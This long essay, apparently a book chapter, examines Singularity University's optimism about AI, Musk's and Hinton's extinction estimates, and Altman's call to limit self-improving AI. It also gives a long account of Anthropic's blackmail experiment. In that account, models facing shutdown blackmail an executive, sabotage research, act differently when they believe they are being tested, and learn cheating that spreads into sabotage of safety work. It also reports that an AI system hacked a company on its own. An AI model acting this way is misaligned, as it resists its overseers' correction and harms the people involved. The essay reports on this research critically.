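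Around that time the school became a for-profit company and bought the Singularity Summits. Bloomberg Businessweek investigated the results in *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* (2018). Google had been paying about half the cost of the summer programme, $1.5 million a year, and the programme was by then free for students. In 2017 Google withdrew the money, and the school suspended the programme and dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff. Executives could still take a week-long course for $14,500. The school held 10 conferences that year, planned 18 for the next, and raised $32 million from investors led by Boeing and the investment firm WestRiver. Vivek Wadhwa, who had run the faculty until 2013, said the school had "lost its soul."

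The school's chief executive disputed part of this. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) wrote that he had decided to pause and redesign the programme months before Google acted, that the pause led to the job cuts, and that Google still supported another of the school's projects. He may well be right about the order of events, but even on his account, the school paused the part that was free to students and expanded the parts that customers paid for. He had told Bloomberg's reporter that the school needed to make money to have a lasting effect, and admitted that it was "nowhere near" helping the billion people its students talked about.

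A blogger who calls himself Socrates was harsher. He argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that the school had succeeded mainly at growing and at spreading "the hype of its own legend". He thought Wikipedia and Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, did far more to educate people for the money. That is hard to deny if the measure is how many people learn something.

Today the school sells executive courses and advice to companies, and its partners hold summits in countries such as Spain, Brazil and South Africa. The school also runs Abundance360, an invitation-only programme that Diamandis founded in 2013. Abundance360 describes its members as more than 600 founders, entrepreneurs and investors who lead companies worth between $10 million and $10 billion. It promises them early access to new technologies and says it will help them "create wealth" and solve global problems. Its main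 event is the annual Abundance Summit near Los Angeles.

People like these pay to learn how to profit from AI, and a company that depends on their renewals has little reason to tell them that somebody should stop building AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite incentive, since many of its donors give because they are afraid. The company's incentive doesn't make its teaching wrong, but it is a reason to check how much the members hear about danger.

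### How much time danger gets

The early courses were open about the dangers. The Mail & Guardian published a report by a journalist who attended a three-day course at Fox Studios in Los Angeles in 2012. Dan Barry, a former astronaut who taught robotics, showed videos of swarming drones and walking robots, most of them funded by the American military. He said that people would eventually be too slow to control such machines, so engineers would make them autonomous, and added, "And where does that end? Terminator." The geneticist Craig Venter pointed out that the Ebola virus has a very small genome, and said no parent wants their child to be the first on the block to make the virus. The journalist heard no practical proposal for preventing this.

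Simon Levene, a British investor, paid $5,000 for the three-day course and thought it was cheap, but he told the journalist that the ethical and regulatory questions were "just being glossed over". He trusted neither the market nor governments to deal with them and wanted international oversight. His complaint fits the rest of the journalist's report, in which speakers describe a danger and the course moves on to the next invention.

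Some of the faculty specialised in risk. Marc Goodman, a former police officer who chaired policy, law and ethics, wrote a 2015 book on how criminals exploit new technology. Neil Jacobstein, who led the teaching on AI and robotics, had helped to write the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines for nanotechnology. Wadhwa co-wrote a 2017 book arguing that people's choices about technology could lead to a future like *Star Trek* or one like *Mad Max*. The school's news site, Singularity Hub, reports on AI risks among its stories about breakthroughs. The school has taught mostly about people misusing machines and has paid less attention to machines that people cannot control.

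The 2024 Abundance Summit gave the subject more prominence than usual, with a session called the "Great AI Debate" and a panel with Kurzweil, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat and Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. According to a summary, *AI Panel Discussion* (2024), Harris said that the benefits of AI cannot be separated from its risks, because a system that can teach biology can also explain how to make a bioweapon. Kurzweil had made almost the same point to Joy in 2000, to argue against giving up the technology. Gawdat thought fear and greed made it impossible to slow AI down. The 29-minute recording also covers machine sentience, human identity, school reform and questions from the audience, which left very little time to examine whether Gawdat was right.

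Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2026* advertised that year's theme as "The Rise of Superintelligence & Humanoid Robots". But none of the first 24 recordings listed in Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* has a title that mentions safety, alignment or risk. Three of the sessions are about digital currencies. One workshop offered members "Your First AI Employee, Not Your Assistant", the kind of independent AI agent that worries safety researchers most.

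Titles are a crude measure, since a speaker can bring up danger under any title. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and the first guest, has said elsewhere that people may one day need to unplug AI systems that improve themselves. But the list of speakers supports the same conclusion as the titles. Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2027* lists 2026 speakers including Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate who campaigned on the threat of automation to jobs, but nobody it describes as an AI safety researcher. Members could therefore hear a case that AI will hurt workers, but they were much less likely to hear a specialist explain why a superintelligence might be impossible to control.

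### Fear as the thing to cure

Singularity University's *The Abundance Summit made one thing clear* is an account of the event by Cody Hanson, a marketing manager at the school. Diamandis told the audience that their mindset was their greatest tool as leaders, which Hanson takes to mean moving from fear or anxiety to "agency". Hanson advises readers both to be sceptical and to imagine the best possible future, but does not discuss extinction or loss of control. He concludes that the main challenge will be "the quality of our choices" rather than the technology.

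That conclusion assumes people will still be the ones choosing. Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky feared a machine that could take the choice away, and in the Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy, people lose it gradually by relying on machines. Better choices would help only before that happens. Members who took this seriously would want to know which choices have to come first, and a general appeal to leadership does not identify them.

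In *Abundance*, the 2012 bestseller he wrote with the journalist Steven Kotler, Diamandis argues that people are afraid because the human brain evolved to notice threats before anything else, and the news media feed it a constant supply of them. People therefore miss slow improvements. There is good evidence for this, since surveys regularly find that most people don't know how far world poverty has fallen. But a bias towards fear would make people worry about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the bias isn't evidence either way. It also doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who was optimistic about AI for decades, became afraid after watching his own field succeed.

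In 2026 Diamandis and Kotler published another book, *We Are as Gods*. Its title echoes the writer Stewart Brand, who wrote in 1968 that people are as gods and might as well get good at it. Diamandis made a similar point at the summit by quoting the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technologies". Wilson's remark describes the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered germs well, since people may use such power badly, but it leaves out the possibility that the godlike power will belong to the machine.

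Diamandis also blames films for teaching people to expect killer robots, and he has launched the Future Vision XPRIZE for more hopeful films.

### Musk's answer to Diamandis

In the January 2026 interview, Diamandis wanted reassurance from Musk and got only some of it. He asked how the world could reach "universal high income", in which everyone can have almost any goods and services they want, instead of social unrest. "Why not both?" Musk answered, and confirmed that he was predicting both. He said that so much would change that people would be terrified, and that those who got everything they wanted might find that their work no longer mattered. When Diamandis asked whether he was optimistic, Musk said he was less optimistic than Diamandis but more optimistic than most people.

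Musk thought AI could already do at least half of the jobs that involve only information, but that companies would be slow to change. He predicted that firms run entirely by AI would then drive those that still employed people out of business, just as one laptop with a spreadsheet can outperform a building full of clerks. Robots would later do the physical work. Output would grow faster than the supply of money, so prices would fall.

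Even if prices fall by 90 percent, though, someone with no income still cannot buy anything. Diamandis asked whether governments would tax the companies' profits and hand out the money. Musk said at first that the plan was not about redistribution, but later suggested that governments could simply send everyone cheques. He admitted that he hadn't "got this all figured out". His forecast of abundance therefore depends on a political decision he did not explain, during a period when he expects unrest. Diamandis said the next three to seven years worried him more than the long run.

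Musk also advised people not to save for retirement, because in ten or twenty years it wouldn't matter. This is bad advice even for someone who thinks his forecast is probably right. If abundance arrives, people who saved will have missed a few holidays, but if it doesn't, people who didn't save may spend their old age in poverty. Fortune (2026) noted that many Americans already have little or nothing put away. Musk said it was "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right", because it makes for a happier life. Optimism may make people happier, but it is a poor rule for decisions in which one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other.

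Musk applied similar reasoning to the danger from AI. He had once advised slowing its development, and he signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. Now he thought trying to slow it was pointless, since he could be "a spectator or a participant" but could not stop it. As a participant, he could at least try to steer AI in a good direction. But his company, xAI, is one more competitor in the race, and each competitor can make the same argument. Dave Blundin, Diamandis's co-host, remarked that nobody had a system for making AI go well, and neither Diamandis nor Musk disagreed.

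Musk's plan for safety is to build AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty. He said a machine forced to believe falsehoods might go insane, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving conflicting orders. A curious machine, in his view, would look after people because "we are more interesting than a bunch of rocks".

Honesty is a sensible aim, because people can correct a machine more easily if it reports what it is doing. But an honest machine can still have terrible goals. Curiosity offers even less protection. Scientists find mice more interesting than rocks, and they harm mice in experiments. A curious superintelligence might also find people less interesting than something else it could make with the land and energy they use. Musk also said that many AIs would exist and compete as living things do. If so, competition would favour the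 AIs best at gaining resources, which may not be the ones that love beauty.

He also expected AGI in 2026 and was confident that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. With less than a month of 2026 left, Epoch AI's November tests on ordinary office work suggest that AGI has not yet arrived.

Musk and Diamandis have joked about who benefits from this optimism. At the start of the interview, Musk asked his company's chatbot, Grok, to make fun of Diamandis, and it compared his smile to that of someone who had found "a new way to monetize hope". On another occasion, according to Fortune (2026), Diamandis asked whether money would start to lose its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much." Fortune put Musk's wealth at more than $1.1 trillion after SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

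### Where Musk's 10 to 20 percent came from

Musk had given a much more alarming answer at Diamandis's own summit two years earlier. Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* dates his session to 19 March 2024. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* quotes him as saying there was "some chance that it will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 10 or 20 percent. He did not explain how he reached the figure, and he thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger. A year later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20 percent.

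Hinton therefore gave the figure of 10 to 20 percent before Musk did. He explained it in June 2024 while answering questions at an event held by METR. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the first part of his answer, that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". He added that he didn't usually give this higher figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he arrived at 10 to 20 percent after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

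Hinton can reasonably adjust his view when well-informed colleagues disagree, since averages of several people's forecasts often beat individual ones. But his adjusted view is a summary of opinions, and some of those people probably formed theirs partly by listening to him. Treating Musk's estimate and Hinton's as separate evidence therefore counts the same opinion twice.

News coverage made the figure look more certain than it was. In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported that Hinton now put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He had given the same range six months earlier, so the headline overstates how recently he had changed his mind. By September 2026, such numbers had reached a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate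 breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that leading researchers put the odds of extinction at 10 percent, 20 percent or more.

Hinton has an argument for being worried, though he doesn't derive a number from it. ZME Science quotes him as asking how many examples there are of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. He could think of only one, a mother controlled by her baby, and that took a lot of evolution to make possible. The example helps his opponents a little, because it shows that the less intelligent party can be safe if the more intelligent one cares about it. Hinton has since suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, which is the alignment problem.

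Musk's conclusion that the benefits outweigh the danger needs more support than he gave it. A 10 to 20 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 million to 1.6 billion deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. The benefits might be enormous too, but most of them would still arrive if people took longer, so the useful comparison is between building AI quickly and building it more carefully. Musk did not estimate how much a delay would lower the risk. If he thinks delay is impossible, his argument rests on that belief, and the size of the benefits hardly matters.

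### The evidence for abundance

Diamandis has much better evidence about the past. The World Bank estimates that more than a third of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and about a tenth do now. The United Nations estimates that 93 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990, and 37 in 2023. These are among the best things that have ever happened, and Diamandis is right that too few people know about them.

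Technology deserves only part of the credit, however. Hundreds of millions of the people who escaped poverty were in China, where growth took off after the government let farmers sell their own crops and opened the country to trade. Vaccines saved many children, but governments and aid agencies had to pay for and deliver them. The Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise in 2025, for the first time this century, after rich countries cut aid, even though the technology was still available. These examples weaken the idea that inventions solve "grand challenges" by themselves, and lend some support to Diamandis's emphasis on choices.

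Computing has become vastly cheaper since 1983, but education and medicine have not. Diamandis likes to say that a Masai warrior with a mobile phone has better communications than the American president had 25 years earlier. That is true, but he also told Musk that American college tuition had risen by 900 percent, or tenfold, since 1983. Consumer prices in general a little more than tripled over that time. He complained too that the United States spends more on health than any other country and gets poor results.

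Diamandis answers that AI will succeed where earlier computers failed because it can teach and diagnose by itself. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes the old price trends will continue. AI tutoring is already cheap, and expert labour accounts for much of what people pay universities and hospitals. He expects labour and intelligence to become so cheap that things cost little more than their materials and electricity.

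Some prices would not fall that way. A house in a popular city is expensive mainly because of the land, and robots can't make more of it. Companies with little competition could also keep their prices high and take the savings as profit. Hanson reports Diamandis's prediction that humanoid robots will cost less than a dollar an hour by the mid-2030s. That is less than a seventh of the American federal minimum wage, so a person with only physical labour to sell could not compete. The robots that lowered prices would also take away many people's wages, and the benefits would again depend on who owned the machines and what governments did.

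### What a good record can't rule out

Even if every forecast of abundance were right, that would not show that AI is safe. Child mortality is an average over more than a hundred million births a year. Doctors can compare countries, drop treatments that fail and copy ones that work, so the average improves even though terrible things still happen in some places. Extinction would happen once and everywhere, so there would be no average to improve and no country that did better to copy.

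As with Kurzweil's appeal to history, a long good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a danger had a one in five chance of killing everyone in any thirty-year period, which combines the top of Musk's range with Hinton's time limit. Humanity would still survive two hundred years of it about 23 percent of the time. Two centuries of industrial progress without an extinction are therefore evidence against a risk of that size, but they do not rule it out. This assumes the danger was present throughout. If it comes from machines more intelligent than people, which have never existed before, those two centuries did not test it.

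The optimists reasonably reply that people have become much better at making their dangerous inventions safe. Flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago because investigators study each crash and engineers fix what went wrong. Richer societies can afford more of this work, and AI can help with it. AI may also protect people from other dangers, such as new diseases. Musk went further and said that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots. That is an exaggeration, since governments can also raise taxes or cut spending, but stopping AI would certainly have drawbacks.

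This reply works as long as people survive the first failures and learn from them. Diamandis had such a failure himself in January 2021, when he held the Abundance360 summit in person near Los Angeles despite a local stay-at-home order. He relied on repeated Covid tests to keep the virus out, but more than twenty people caught it. He later wrote that he had been wrong to believe he could create an "immunity bubble".

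He could learn from that mistake because the harm was limited and he could still change his plans. Much of what goes wrong with AI will probably be like this, and his optimism is reasonable for those problems. But somebody would have to find the mistake beforehand in the case of a superintelligence that people cannot correct. The larger the benefits Diamandis expects, the more his members would lose if nobody found it, so his own argument for abundance is a reason to put safety on the programme.

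## Peter Diamandis's claim that AI learned bad behaviour from science fiction

By June 2026 Diamandis was blaming films such as *The Terminator* for AI's bad behaviour as well as for people's fear of it. In Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026), he said that Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed people in 96 percent of cases when they threatened to shut it down. He said that Anthropic had since traced the behaviour to "all these dystopian movies" in the training data, and that people had been "literally training AI to be misaligned".

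Diamandis's remedy was the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for hopeful science-fiction films. He hoped it would put ten thousand positive storylines on YouTube, where they would encourage people and give AI better examples to learn from.

The prize's second purpose came later. When the competition began in March, Fortune (2026) reported that Diamandis was tired of films about doomsday. In April, in The James Altucher Show's *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic* (2026), he was still worried about people's fear. Anthropic published its explanation in May, and Diamandis told Keating that the prize had "a much bigger purpose all of a sudden". Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* calls the prize a "direct response" to the training problem, but the prize began before Diamandis heard about that problem, which is a reason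 to check how well the prize addresses it.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic reported the first version of the experiment in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The emails showed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or try blackmail, and in most runs it tried blackmail.

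A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several companies. In its main blackmail scenario, an AI called Alex is instructed to serve American interests, but the company is changing direction. An executive called Kyle plans to wipe Alex that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

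The scenario put two kinds of pressure on the model, the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's. When the researchers removed one, the other was still enough to make some models act harmfully. When they removed both, none of the 16 models did so in any run. The models therefore blackmailed people only when something in the situation looked like a motive.

Diamandis's figure is correct for one Claude model in one version of one scenario. His wording could easily make a listener think that Claude had done this to real people, but Anthropic said it had seen no such case outside tests. Fortune (2025) also quoted the researchers as saying that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real work usually offers other options.

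### What Anthropic said about the cause

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour when it trained Claude to be helpful and harmless. The behaviour might have spread from another part of the training. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

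They settled mainly on the third. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools to do a job. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to run a company's email.

If the model fell back on its original training text, it must have learned from that text how an AI is expected to behave, and the researchers say the source was "most likely" science fiction. They did not trace the blackmail to particular documents, or train a model without science fiction to see whether it behaved better.

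Anthropic's short post on X made a simpler and bolder claim. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the post said the company believed that the behaviour came originally from online writing in which AI is "evil and interested in self-preservation". Many news reports then led with fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Diamandis exaggerated Anthropic's claim by replacing internet text with films and presenting the company's belief as a finding.

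Diamandis's most important omission is the gap in the safety training. Leaving it out puts the blame on Hollywood and makes better films seem the natural remedy. But the company was at least equally to blame, because it had given a model new powers without teaching it how to use them. "Internet text" also includes news stories, forum arguments and the work of people who warn about AI, so if gloomy writing makes models worse, Yudkowsky's essays may have contributed as well as *The Terminator*.

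### Playing the part of an AI

In the proposed mechanism, a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To predict well, it has to learn how different speakers and characters behave, including how a lawyer would continue a letter or a villain would continue a speech. Later training teaches it to answer as one particular character, a helpful assistant. When this later training did not cover a situation, the model may go back to predicting what an AI would do in a similar story.

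According to The Next Web (2026), "Claude did what the stories said it would do." The blackmail scenario does read like a science fiction story, with a machine facing shutdown, a guilty secret and a deadline.

Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this by changing the AI's name in a related test, where the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Its safety training had been about a character called Claude, and it seems to have applied less of that training to characters with other names. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

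The Next Web found the explanation reassuring, because a model that continues a story is less mysterious than one with goals of its own. The explanation is partly reassuring, since companies can change how a model expects an AI to behave by giving it different text. But a model that plays a villain while it controls a real email account sends real threats. One of the models reasoned that it served American interests, that it could not do so once Kyle had wiped it, and that it therefore had to stop him. The Singularity Institute expected this reasoning from a machine with almost any goal. The experiment cannot show whether the model worked it out or repeated something it had read, but the threat to Kyle is the same in both cases.

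### Changing the text and measuring the behaviour

The best way to test the idea is to train models on different descriptions of AI and compare how the models behave. Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic did a version of this in January 2025, training models on invented documents that said Claude often cheats to get a high score but gave no examples of how. The models became more likely to flatter users and seek rewards, although ordinary later training removed the worst effects.

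Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a much more thorough test by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of a word. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. Two more had ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in dangerous situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

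The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action. The invented documents covered the first set of scenarios but not the second. The last column shows results for the first set after ordinary assistant training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

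| Training text | First set | Second set | First set, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text without AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Diamandis is right that writing about AI affects how AI behaves. Removing it from the training data made the models behave better, and adding good examples made them behave much better, even in scenarios that the examples did not cover. But the filter removed news and research as well as stories about evil robots, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from fiction.

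The evidence that bad examples do damage is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of harmful choices only from 45 to 51 percent, and choosing at random would give 50 percent. The researchers trained each version only once, so such a small difference could easily be due to chance. After assistant training, the model with extra bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text, perhaps because the examples had made it better at recognising behaviour to avoid. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of initial training, the rate rose to between 67 and 74 percent, and was still over 42 percent after assistant training.

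Tice and colleagues also tried hopeful fiction, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the idea behind the prize. One set had 5,219 stories, about 880 million tokens, that rewrote old books to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion. Another set had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose nature was not specified. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents about AI in dangerous situations. The researchers suggest that stories spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn's adventures to a decision about its own shutdown.

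Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, using larger models. They had a model write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on just 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misbehaviour, although none of them was specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, to a collection of documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Their best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

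Both groups' results can be right. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons as well as its actions, and showed it staying calm in difficult conversations, which is closer to what the researchers wanted the model to learn. The larger models may also have been better at learning from a plot. But Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and that any stories about a kind, ethical AI might have been enough.

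The success of good stories also does not prove that bad ones caused the blackmail. If the model's training data lacked examples of an AI handling such a situation well, adding them would help whether or not the data also included stories about HAL.

### Other explanations

A model might also blackmail people because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by almost any means. Kutasov and colleagues think this was not the main cause. They gave several versions of a small Claude model further training by trial and reward, and their behaviour improved. But they chose training tasks meant to make the model harmless, which were the tasks most likely to improve its behaviour. The experiment did not test the suspected cause, which is rewards for other work, such as programming.

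There is separate evidence that such rewards can do harm. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their stories and documents would prevent this.

The scenario itself may also explain the blackmail. If testers remove every good option, put a secret in the emails and tell the model to think about the long term, they are practically steering it towards blackmail. This is a good reason not to treat 96 percent as a forecast of how often an AI at work would blackmail somebody. It does not excuse the models, since they could have accepted the shutdown. According to The Jerusalem Post, they also often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

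To check whether the models knew they were in a test and were giving the testers the drama they seemed to want, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it said it was a test. If it had been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test. Both rates are far below the 96 percent found without the question, so the question itself may have made the model more careful.

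The same result makes good scores harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in these tests, but the blackmail scenario was already famous when Anthropic trained the model. For most of their experiments they therefore used models whose original training text was older than the report on the scenario, which makes those experiments better evidence than the perfect score.

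So fiction probably contributed to the blackmail, but nobody has measured how much. The gap in safety training is the best supported of the proposed causes, because several different ways of filling it worked.

### Could the prize change how AI behaves?

Entrants had to submit a film of up to three minutes and a written treatment of up to 12 pages, according to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*. The winner receives $100,000 and $2.5 million towards a feature film, and four other finalists receive $100,000 each. The crowdfunding site Republic names *The Gifted* as the winner and is selling the public a share of the film's future revenue.

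If Diamandis gets his ten thousand entries, each with a full-length treatment at 500 words a page and three minutes of continuous speech, they would total about 65 million words, or 86 million tokens. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and the entries would be about three parts in a million of a 30-trillion-token training set. The main experiments by Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of invented text to train far smaller models. If the films reached YouTube without the treatments, the total would fall to about 6 million tokens.

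However, the amount of text matters less if a company selects it and uses it late in training. Anthropic got a clear effect from 14 million tokens that way. A company could collect the entries and do the same, but it would have little reason to, because it can have a model write as many stories as it likes, probably for a few thousand dollars, and make every one show the behaviour it wants.

That control over the content seems to matter a great deal. The most efficient training text that Kutasov and colleagues found was 3 million tokens of conversation rather than fiction. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. As a last step in writing the text, Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left that step out, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests, hardly better than the 22 percent before training.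 Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended values they were trained on first.

XPRIZE wants a compelling and hopeful vision of a future with technology, which could be a film about clean energy with no AI in it. Even a film with a friendly robot might teach a model very little about what to do when someone wants to switch it off. The useful documents in the study by Tice and colleagues often showed an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, which a story where nothing tempts the AI would not show.

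XPRIZE also had trouble controlling what people sent in. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, it removed videos from its YouTube playlist if it considered them inconsistent with its values. Such problems are normal in an open competition, but the remaining videos would still be a poor basis for a model's character.

These numbers could still understate the effect of a hit film. People have written far more about *The Terminator* than its script contains, and language models learn from all of it. If the winning film became as famous, its picture of AI would spread online for decades through reviews, summaries and fan fiction. But few films become that famous, and any effect would come too late for the models companies are training now.

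Google, which is helping to make the winning film and also trains some of the most powerful models, says the competition is meant to inspire the next generation. That is a reasonable aim for a film, and close to what Diamandis wanted before May. But companies can train better-behaved models without more optimistic films, because they can add their own examples to their training data. Frightening stories about AI may also be useful to people, for example by helping them notice when someone has given an untested model access to a company's email.

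## Sam Altman's call for limits on self-improving AI and the measurements that bear on it

In June 2025 Sam Altman was nearly as cheerful about superintelligence as Diamandis. By December 2026 he was asking for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. He said he regretted having to reach this conclusion because he was a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

### From a gentle singularity to a limit

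In *The Gentle Singularity*, Clark (2025) posted to a mailing list an extract from Altman's 2025 essay of the same name. The extract begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman wrote that AI was already helping researchers to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected robots to build data centres and more robots. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes the forecast as several feedback loops running at once. Altman said that people had to solve the alignment problem, but he treated this as a step towards cheap superintelligence for everyone, not as a reason to slow down.

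He also predicted that AI systems would start to produce new insights of their own in 2026, and that robots might do useful work in the real world in 2027. The first prediction came true, most clearly in mathematics.

In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived and would be "awesome for the world" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A few days earlier, an OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, on its own. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said he was already looking beyond superintelligence and was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

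The December interview was on a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Altman said there that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Over eighteen months, he had placed the decisive moment first in the past, then in the present and then in the future. Nobody can check any of the three claims, because "singularity" has no agreed threshold.

Altman's view of self-improvement changed more clearly. In 2025 he saw it as a reason to expect abundance. Now he said that his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong was "not super-high". A week earlier he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. He said in the interview that people should still be able to understand the world and predict what will happen in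 it. This is Vinge's worry about the event horizon. Altman's essay had said that humanity was already past that horizon, but he now wanted to avoid crossing it.

News reports disagree about who would set the limits. In Newsweek, Sanders (2026) writes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that governments would have to set them, while Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that AI laboratories would agree on them. Altman's quoted words name neither, but the second reading fits better with his comment in November that he hoped companies could agree "to common limits" as a field. The difference matters because an agreement between companies binds only those that join, and any of them can leave when a rival gets ahead. A law binds everyone in the country that passes it, though not companies elsewhere.

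Altman still expects AI to make society much richer, and he told the podcast that the common cold would disappear. He also thinks the limit need not be permanent, because "people will get smarter". But a limit tied to human intelligence can rise only if human intelligence does, and intelligence amplification has so far advanced much more slowly than AI. If that continues, either the limit would become permanent or commercial pressure would end it.

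### Who gains from such statements

Critics have long accused Altman of salesmanship. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called the essay a classic example of his futurism, which hypes AGI while playing down its arrival, and noted that such essays often hint at OpenAI's next products. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticizes many of his statements for sounding more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead accused Altman of using the essay to try to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not.

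These criticisms fit the essay better than the interview. A company that needs enormous investment benefits when people believe its product will soon change the world and do no harm, but it is less clear how it benefits when its chief executive says somebody should restrict that product. A shared limit could still help OpenAI, though. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's, and a company at risk of falling behind has a reason to want everyone to slow down.

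On the other side, OpenAI gave something up in November by publishing measurements of its progress that it had kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Altman may well have mixed motives, but knowing them would not show whether AI is about to improve itself out of control.

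### Good's argument as numbered premises

Altman's worry rests on Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In 2010 Chalmers set the argument out in steps, so that doubters could say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person. "AI++" is at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. In simplified form, he argued:

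1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

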